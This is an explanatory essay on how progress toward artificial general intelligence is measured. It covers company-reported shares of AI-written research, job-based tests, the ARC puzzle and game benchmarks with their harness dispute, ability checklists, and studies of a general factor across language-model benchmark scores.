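AI companies now report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude could write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the work engineers used to do. Suppose a team wrote 100 lines a day before it had AI, and now adds 500, of which Claude writes 400. Claude's share is 80%, but the engineers still write 100 lines a day.

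Anthropic's newer measure is meant to capture responsibility. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and a model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own. The total also depends on how the company divides research into pieces. If it counts a hundred routine experiments as a hundred pieces and the choice of research direction as one, the percentage will be high even if people make every important decision.

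OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

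These figures come from inside the companies, where AI does real work under real deadlines, which no outside benchmark can reproduce. But the companies choose the definitions, hold the data and benefit from impressive results. If a company's definition stays the same, the trend in its measure is more trustworthy than the level. Outside researchers could check the level by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers were a small check of that kind, with less flattering results.

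### Objections to work as a test

Brand and Burnham expect even a perfect score on these benchmarks to change jobs more than replace them, because people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. A job is a mixture of tasks, and a benchmark usually consists of the ones easiest to write down. In GDPval, the model gets all the context it needs at the start, and it did worse when the team removed some of it. Finding out what a client wants may demand more general intelligence than producing the spreadsheet. This is a good reason to test longer stretches of a job, including the questions and corrections.

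Another complaint is that these tests measure usefulness and expense as much as intelligence. The Remote Labor Index, for example, includes a measure of savings. Suppose one freelance job costs $200 and another $600, and an AI system can do only the cheaper job, for $50. The total falls from $800 to $650, a saving of about 19%. If computing became cheaper, the saving would grow even though the system was no more capable. The main score avoids this problem because it counts only acceptable projects, regardless of cost.

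Usefulness is harder to separate from ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so human-level ability may be irrelevant to how useful a system is. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) cites Nilsson's idea but warns that machines that replace workers, instead of helping them, could concentrate wealth and power. That risk is a strong reason to be careful about making the employment test a goal, but it doesn't affect what a pass would show about the machine.

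Paid work also leaves out what people do unpaid, such as raising their children or comforting a friend. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a similar point about economic definitions of AGI. Nilsson's list partly covers this gap because it includes home health aides and marriage counsellors, who are paid for much of what relatives and friends do. Current benchmarks are far narrower than his list. At least nine of his 22 sample jobs, including dishwasher and farm worker, are mainly physical, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index would include them.

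A better version of Nilsson's test would also measure whether a system can be taught. Examiners could pick a job at random from his list of 1,500, give the system the training a new employee would receive, and see how well it did after a month. Developers couldn't easily prepare for the job, just as they couldn't for an unannounced chore in the coffee test. But someone would have to supervise and judge the work for the whole month, and grading a single finished document in GDPval already takes an expert more than an hour.

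## Are tasks that most people find easy a better test?

A month's trial in a randomly chosen job would show whether a machine can learn, but it would be slow and expensive. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses puzzles to test learning in minutes. Most people can solve them without practice, but when he published them in 2019, no existing machine-learning method seemed able to. Like Moravec's paradox, this suggests looking for machines' weaknesses in tasks that people find easy.

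### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet wants test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the machine, because developers can increase a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data. If they knew the task in advance, an engineer could solve an IQ question and write the solution as a program, which would answer correctly using only the engineer's intelligence.

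Tests also favour whoever knows more, so ARC assumes only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people. This includes knowing that objects hold together and still exist when covered, that one object can push or block another, and that a shape can be symmetrical or lie inside another. The puzzles contain no words, no pictures of real things and no numbers much above 10. If everyone starts with the same knowledge, the remaining difficulty is working out the rule.

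### One ARC puzzle

Each puzzle gives a few examples, about three on average, and each example is a pair of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles:

- **Example 1:** The first grid contains three blue L-shapes, two red squares and a green cross. The second contains a single blue L-shape.
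- **Example 2:** The first grid contains two blue L-shapes and four green crosses. The second contains a green cross.
- **Example 3:** The first grid contains a large yellow rectangle and two small red squares. The second contains a red square.

After the first example, the rule could be "copy the blue shape" or "copy the biggest shape". The second example rules out the blue shape and the third rules out the biggest. "Copy the shape that appears most often" fits all three. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the answer, choosing its height, width and the colour of every cell. Under the 2019 rules, solvers had three tries, and one wrong cell made an answer wrong.

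A program that counts shapes would be useless on a puzzle in which a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Chollet made most of the 1,000 original puzzles by hand, because a developer who figured out how a puzzle-generating program worked could solve all of its puzzles at once. He kept 200 of the original puzzles private.

### From puzzles to games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet helps to run, now maintains the series and holds yearly contests. Its second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces them with simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take, so pressing every button until something works lowers it.

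| Version | Early AI score | Latest AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | No method seemed able to attempt it | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (best contest entry, December 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the harness (December 2026) |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives the latest figure for the first version. ARC Prize reported the 24%, and The Decoder reported the scores below 1%. The December 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the 91.25% and adds that their system ran offline on open-source AI.

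Human results are much steadier. In 2019 Chollet had three people with high IQs attempt the original puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. People can also solve every game in ARC-AGI-3.

### Two scores on one day

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes many moves, and the model receives a new view of the game after each one. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer, which preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense the history of long games.

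The dispute began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test had switched off features that developers normally use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore ran it both ways and published the results for each setting of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows four of the six settings.

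| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run (about $19,000 versus $26,000), presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage on this point. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

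The sources disagree about whether the adapter gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web points out that it uses documented features any developer can call. The December results suggest that rivals can have adapters too. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

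Neither harness explains the games to the model, so both scores reflect real learning. The adapter is closer to the conditions of the human players, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the Standard harness, the model is more like a player who forgets everything between moves except what she has written down. But this harness treats all companies' models alike, and deciding what to write down is a useful ability. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed under these conditions and now publishes both scores.

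Other harnesses add more than memory. One let Astra write and run code, which it used to build separate programs to solve a maze, fight guards and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help. According to The Next Web, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### What a pass shows

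OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the model that began the AGI era. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore holds that failing ARC-AGI-3 shows a system lacks general intelligence, but that passing is not enough to show the system has it.

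Astra's efficiency was still the most surprising part of the result, because ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even when they succeeded. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

That figure includes only experience gained during the game. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may have described many similar games, and most of the human players had presumably played some video games before. Chollet's definition would include this earlier experience, but nobody has a good way to measure it for either Astra or the players.

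### Do the puzzles fall to targeted training?

Chollet suspected in 2019 that someone might find a way to solve ARC puzzles without intelligence, and he planned public contests partly to find out. Some entries look like examples of this. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers further trained a fairly small language model for these puzzles and scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, beating far larger and more expensive models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million parameters that performed competitively without any general pretraining. These networks learned only to solve grid puzzles, so they are narrow systems.

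Systems can also check their own work on these puzzles by guessing a rule, testing whether it reproduces the examples, and revising it until it does. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop and considers it the main development of 2025. AI systems that do mathematics get similar help from a proof checker, but a puzzle rule that fits every example can still be wrong for the new grid.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for because the test games are hidden and each has its own rules. General-purpose models also do best on them. The contest winner scored 72.56%, less than the leading commercial models, though contest entries have much less computing power. High scores are therefore less likely to come from a narrow trick. But four leading companies published ARC scores with their models in 2025, so they have a reason to train on similar games, and outsiders cannot see what they train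 on.

Chollet also listed a more basic weakness: nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else. He hoped that a system that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess. The small networks show that he was right to be cautious, at least about partial success on the puzzles.

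The evidence from Astra is more ambiguous. It scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but the two models initially tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The firm then rebuilt the index with harder tasks. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) reports that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the new version, so the older version may have been too easy to show the improvement.

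### Testing a list of abilities

ARC tests one ability closely, while another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, several broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrower ones at the bottom.

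Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Seeing | 0% | 4% |
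| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and remembering a user's preferences. A single difficult task can hide a weakness like this because the system may find a way around it, such as rereading an entire conversation instead of remembering it. The researchers therefore test each ability separately. They describe kinds of task, with examples, and let testers choose the best tests available. This makes the benchmark hard to saturate, but two careful testers could give the same system different scores.

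*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the others at once. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the test tasks private and having an independent organisation check both the tasks and the results. They do not yet have scores for real systems, because existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

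### Which people should the machine match?

The human baseline affects what a score means as much as the tasks do. Chollet's three people with high IQs showed that the puzzles had solutions, but not how well an average person would do. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level. This excludes anyone who gave up, so a machine that matches the baseline does as well as a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

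The "well-educated adult" is a vaguer standard. Some well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus, which is part of the mathematics test, and it isn't clear what share of well-educated adults would score 100%. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They would give the machine's tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and report what percentage of the sample the machine beats on each faculty. They chose this level of education because many real tasks require knowledge learned at school.

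Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have significant cognitive weaknesses if it falls below the human median on even one faculty. Half of people are below the median on reasoning alone, so at least half would fail this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but most people would still be below the median on at least one faculty. Helen Keller would have been far below it on perception. A weakness is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, unless it is much more severe than the weaknesses people commonly have.

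### Why an average hides a weak spot

GPT-5's zero for storing memories is that deep, and its total of 57% hides it. Suppose that a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. The ordinary mean is 82, the same as for a system that scores 82 on everything. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives much more weight to the low score:

10 / (9 × 1/90 + 1/10) = 10 / 0.2 = 50

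The system that scores 82 on everything still gets 82.

The ordinary mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This suits an exam in which a student can be good at French and bad at geography, but a worker who forgets every instruction can't make up for it with excellent mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

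Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. M(p) is the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is about 72 in the example above. No value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's total from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Fourati's 58% is one point above the total in the table.

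This correction moves the score in a sensible direction, but its size is partly arbitrary. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of 100 for storing memories, rather than zero, its result would be about 36% instead of 24%, yet hardly any test can reliably distinguish a score of one from a score of zero.

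Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things and need not match even if both are accurate. Publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, avoids having to choose an average. A reader who wants a single number should at least see the lowest score next to it.

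### Human abilities as the standard

Both approaches take people as the standard, so they share the problem that French illustrated with his example of seagulls. A machine might be intelligent in a way that these tests can't detect. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence without reference to people.

Chollet replies that human intelligence isn't universal either. People are good at finding the shortest route between points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They can barely reason about shapes in four dimensions. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person climb, swim and play basketball but not survive on the surface of Venus. Any measure of generality therefore has to be defined over a range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can currently assess.

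This is a good reason to use human tasks when comparing machines with people, as most discussions of AGI do. But we then learn little from the score about abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems probably have some such abilities, and that some human abilities may not matter for machines.

### Leaving things out

The two lists also differ on which human abilities matter. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of their ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other people's minds as one of five parts of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Memory accounts for three of the ten abilities on the Hendrycks list and one of the ten faculties on the Burnell list. A system with a poor memory and good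 social understanding would do better on the Burnell list, and neither list is clearly wrong.

Neither list treats creativity as a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues think it is hard to judge objectively and partly covered by other faculties, such as flexible thinking. ARC has the same gap. The foundation wants to address it in ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

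### From abilities to useful work

A system could have every ability on a list and still be bad at combining them. Working out an unstated goal is a large part of ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. Yet thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that finding the goal of a small game is the same ability as finding out what a client needs.

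Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly predict which jobs AI can automate. Burnell and colleagues go further and say that tests of separate abilities can't replace end-to-end tests, in which a system does a whole piece of real work. They consider the two complementary. If an AI bookkeeper makes errors in a client's accounts, only a test on real accounts will reveal the problem before anyone uses it. A memory test might then show that it forgot the client's instructions, so its developers would know what to fix.

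## Do systems that do well in one domain do well in others?

The choice of domain matters much less if the same systems lead on every benchmark. An evaluator could then give every system an inexpensive set of written science questions and skip the freelance projects and simulated laboratories. If the leaders change from one domain to the next, a high score in one domain is weak evidence of ability in others.

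Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to have better memories and do better at spatial puzzles. A correlation measures the strength of such a link. It is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise in perfect step. The average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed that a single underlying quantity, the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

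### One ability behind many scores

In its simplest form, the theory breaks each score into parts:

score = constant + loading × ability + noise

The constant is the average score on the test. Ability is how far a person or system is above or below average on the general factor, and the loading is how strongly the test score depends on that factor. Noise is everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires.

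Researchers usually rescale the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the noise on one test is unrelated to the noise on another, the two tests can correlate only through the ability they share, and the correlation equals the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). If one loading is 0.5 instead, the correlation is 0.45, about the average correlation between people's scores on different tests. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that ability explains, which is 81% for a loading of 0.9 and 25% for 0.5.

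In practice, researchers start with the scores and use factor analysis to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The share it captures depends partly on the number of tests. With four tests, the first component captures at least 25% of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, while for 39 unrelated tests the minimum is below 3%.

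A general factor describes how systems differ, not how capable they are. Researchers have found one in dogs, deer and mice, so finding one in language models wouldn't show that any model is generally intelligent. Factor analysis also misses any weakness that all systems share. If every system scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, there would be no differences in those scores to analyse.

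### The search for a factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks mostly correlated positively, but one factor was not enough to explain them. They settled on three, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting the next word of a text, and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain with a single ability. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the statistical fit was poor.

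A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies and withdrawn models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in 77 models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

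In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the organisation's own benchmark collection, which includes tests of video understanding and computer use as well as written questions. It reports a weaker first component than the studies of written tests. Two papers from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, again find a strong factor in small sets of popular benchmarks.

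| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Recent ones from a set of 39 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
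| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests, but all of them found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Even the three factors in the 2023 study correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. The studies differ on whether one number is enough to summarize a model's ability.

In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation, less than in most of these studies. One reason is that tests for models are less noisy, since they can have thousands of questions and a model doesn't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a human intelligence battery, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore used the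 term "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement, like that of a student who has studied a lot.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index on the idea of a single factor. The index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, so it can compare models released years apart that never took the same tests. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that links the index to the expected score. In its simplest form, such a curve is

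expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's index value, d is the value at which the expected score is 50%, and s is the steepness of the curve. Take two invented benchmarks that both have a d of 140. If s is 0.2, a model at 150 should score 88% and a model at 160 should score 98%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. If s is 0.05, the same models should score 62% and 73%, and there is still room to separate stronger ones.

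Epoch AI found high correlations between the benchmarks behind the index. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. The small difference between the last two figures is the best evidence that the choice of domain hardly matters. However, the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison mostly leaves out differences as wide as that between taking an exam and working in a kitchen.

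The index also changes as Epoch's collection of benchmarks changes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organisation added nine benchmarks in June 2026, in areas such as cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and then another 13, seven of which are used in the index.

### Why scores might rise together

A strong factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose a group of old models averages 20 points on each of two tests, and an equally large group of new models averages 80. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the correlation between the tests is 0.90 because the new models are better at both.

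Krakauer checked whether release date explained the factor by subtracting from each score the score expected of a model released on that date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date is unlikely to explain all of the factor. But a company with more money than its rivals could still beat the trend on every test at once.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is another possible explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family from the same developer, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after a correction for model size.

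That thesis goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Its method, which includes size explicitly, replaced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation with two that explained 41% and 36%. But a version without size gave almost the same result, as long as it allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score, so the curve rather than the size correction seems to have split the factor.

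Even if the factor correlated perfectly with compute, there could still be a general ability, because extra compute could produce it. Adjusting the scores for size would then remove part of that ability too.

The models also learn from much the same internet text, which covers law, medicine, programming and most other school subjects. Training on more of it could improve performance in each subject separately. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument about people in 1916, suggesting that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, rather than on a single ability.

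Developers' priorities could also explain why models that do well in one domain do well in others. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers invest in each improvement separately because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both, but models would improve at tasks nobody has invested in only in the deep world.

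### Telling the explanations apart

To separate these explanations using existing models, researchers would need many systems of similar age, with known compute and training data, that had all been given the same tests. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence up to August 2026 and found little such data. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon (the length of task that a system completes half the time), but only seven had both.

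Which data are missing depends partly on whether a system is closed or open-weight. Companies had stopped disclosing what outsiders need to estimate compute, so none of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample had an estimate. None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. METR's tests also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. These results share tasks and methods, which can give them all the same error, so they are not independent confirmations.

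Costa chose the systems for a forecasting project and doesn't claim they represent the whole field. The audit still shows why more analysis of public scores is unlikely to settle the question.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of extra training, each in a different domain such as law, chess or chemistry, then test every copy in all those domains and in some that no copy had trained on. Improvement across domains would favour the deep explanation, and improvement only in the trained domain would favour the contingent one.

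Epoch AI suggests an easier check, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether its scores follow the general trend. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a search for unusual tests would turn up too many exceptions to the trend.

### Results that depart from the trend

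Epoch AI's second component is one such exception. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is only weak support for the contingent explanation, because the component was barely distinguishable from chance.

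Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between his tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is arithmetic, because a model that is above its own overall level on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average of about −0.25.

Two clearly positive correlations remained, one between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and the other between school arithmetic and programming. Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened among models released since September 2024, but that result rests on only four models.

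Models that do well on one kind of creative task tend to do well on others, but creativity is partly separate from reasoning and general knowledge. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scored 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation across the areas. The overall creativity score correlated at only 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

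A model's score on a humour test is therefore a good guide to its storytelling and a much weaker guide to its reasoning. Some of the gap could be noise, because reasoning was measured with a single task. Beaty and colleagues have better evidence from two experiments on a smaller set of tasks. Telling models to be creative raised their scores about four times as much as switching on their reasoning mode. On the same tasks, models' creativity varied less across domains than people's did.

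A general index is also a poor predictor of whether a system will succeed at a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of a model that averages 79.8% on a mathematics exam. The average doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong, even when one question is very easy and another is very hard.

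An alternative is to rate each question on 18 scales, usually from 0 to 5. A question about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved might require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A system's results on many rated questions determine its level on each scale. For example, a system might have levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task might require 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its average level is higher than the task's.

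One of the scales measures volume rather than an ability, because a long task can be hard even when every step is easy. A model that gets each of ten sums right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting them all right (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A low score on a long task can therefore look like weak reasoning when it comes from small slips that add up.

Zhou and colleagues had an AI model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, then tested 15 language models on the questions. The scales predicted success on individual questions better than programs that learned from the questions' wording, especially on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people. This is good evidence that different kinds of training improve different abilities.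 It doesn't show that the 18 scales predict better than one general ability combined with one difficulty rating per question, which would be the fairest comparison.

### Which domains add information?

A new test adds more information when it correlates less with the index. If the correlation is r, the index leaves roughly 1 − r² of the test's variation unexplained. For the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, the median r is 0.90, which leaves about 19% unexplained, and the lowest is 0.46, which leaves about 79%. Because these benchmarks are also used to calculate the index, it would probably explain less of the variation in an independent test.

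Some of the difference between a model's score in a domain and the score expected from the index is noise. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same models on new questions of the same kind. If a model beats its expected score both times, the domain provides information that the index does not.

Written tests of academic knowledge add the least new information. In the sample that Ilić and Gignac used, the three groups of subject-knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with each other, so the researchers learned almost nothing new about how the models ranked from a second group. GPQA's graduate science questions have the largest weight in Epoch AI's first component, which makes them a good cheap substitute for the index but a poor addition to it.

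Computer use, vision and creative work are better candidates for separate domains. Individual results suggest that learning new games and carrying out long research projects are too. GPT-6 Astra's big jump on ARC-AGI-3 did not show at first on the Intelligence Index. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost equally well on freelance projects, but far more of Astra's papers passed the integrity check in the national-laboratory study. These few results can't establish a trend, but a single index would hide such differences.

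A test that ranks models in the same order as the index can still be useful for comparing machines with people. GPT-5 did far better at planning chemical syntheses than at reading NMR spectra, yet models might rank in the same order on both tasks. The rank correlation would then be perfect even if every model were better than chemists at the first task and much worse at the second. Detecting that difference would require a human baseline in each domain.

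## Does success on narrow tests lead toward general intelligence?

Comparing systems shows which tests rank them alike, but not whether a higher score on one narrow test brings general intelligence any closer. A company that calls a record score a step toward AGI may mean that the score shows how much progress the field has made, that work on the test has produced a method that will be useful elsewhere, or that a system trained for the test also gets better at other things. Any one of these can be true without the others.

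### Monkeys, trees and the moon

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single line that ends at AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, illustrates the fallacy with IBM's description of its quiz program Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems" and similar claims about Deep Blue and OpenAI's GPT-3. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

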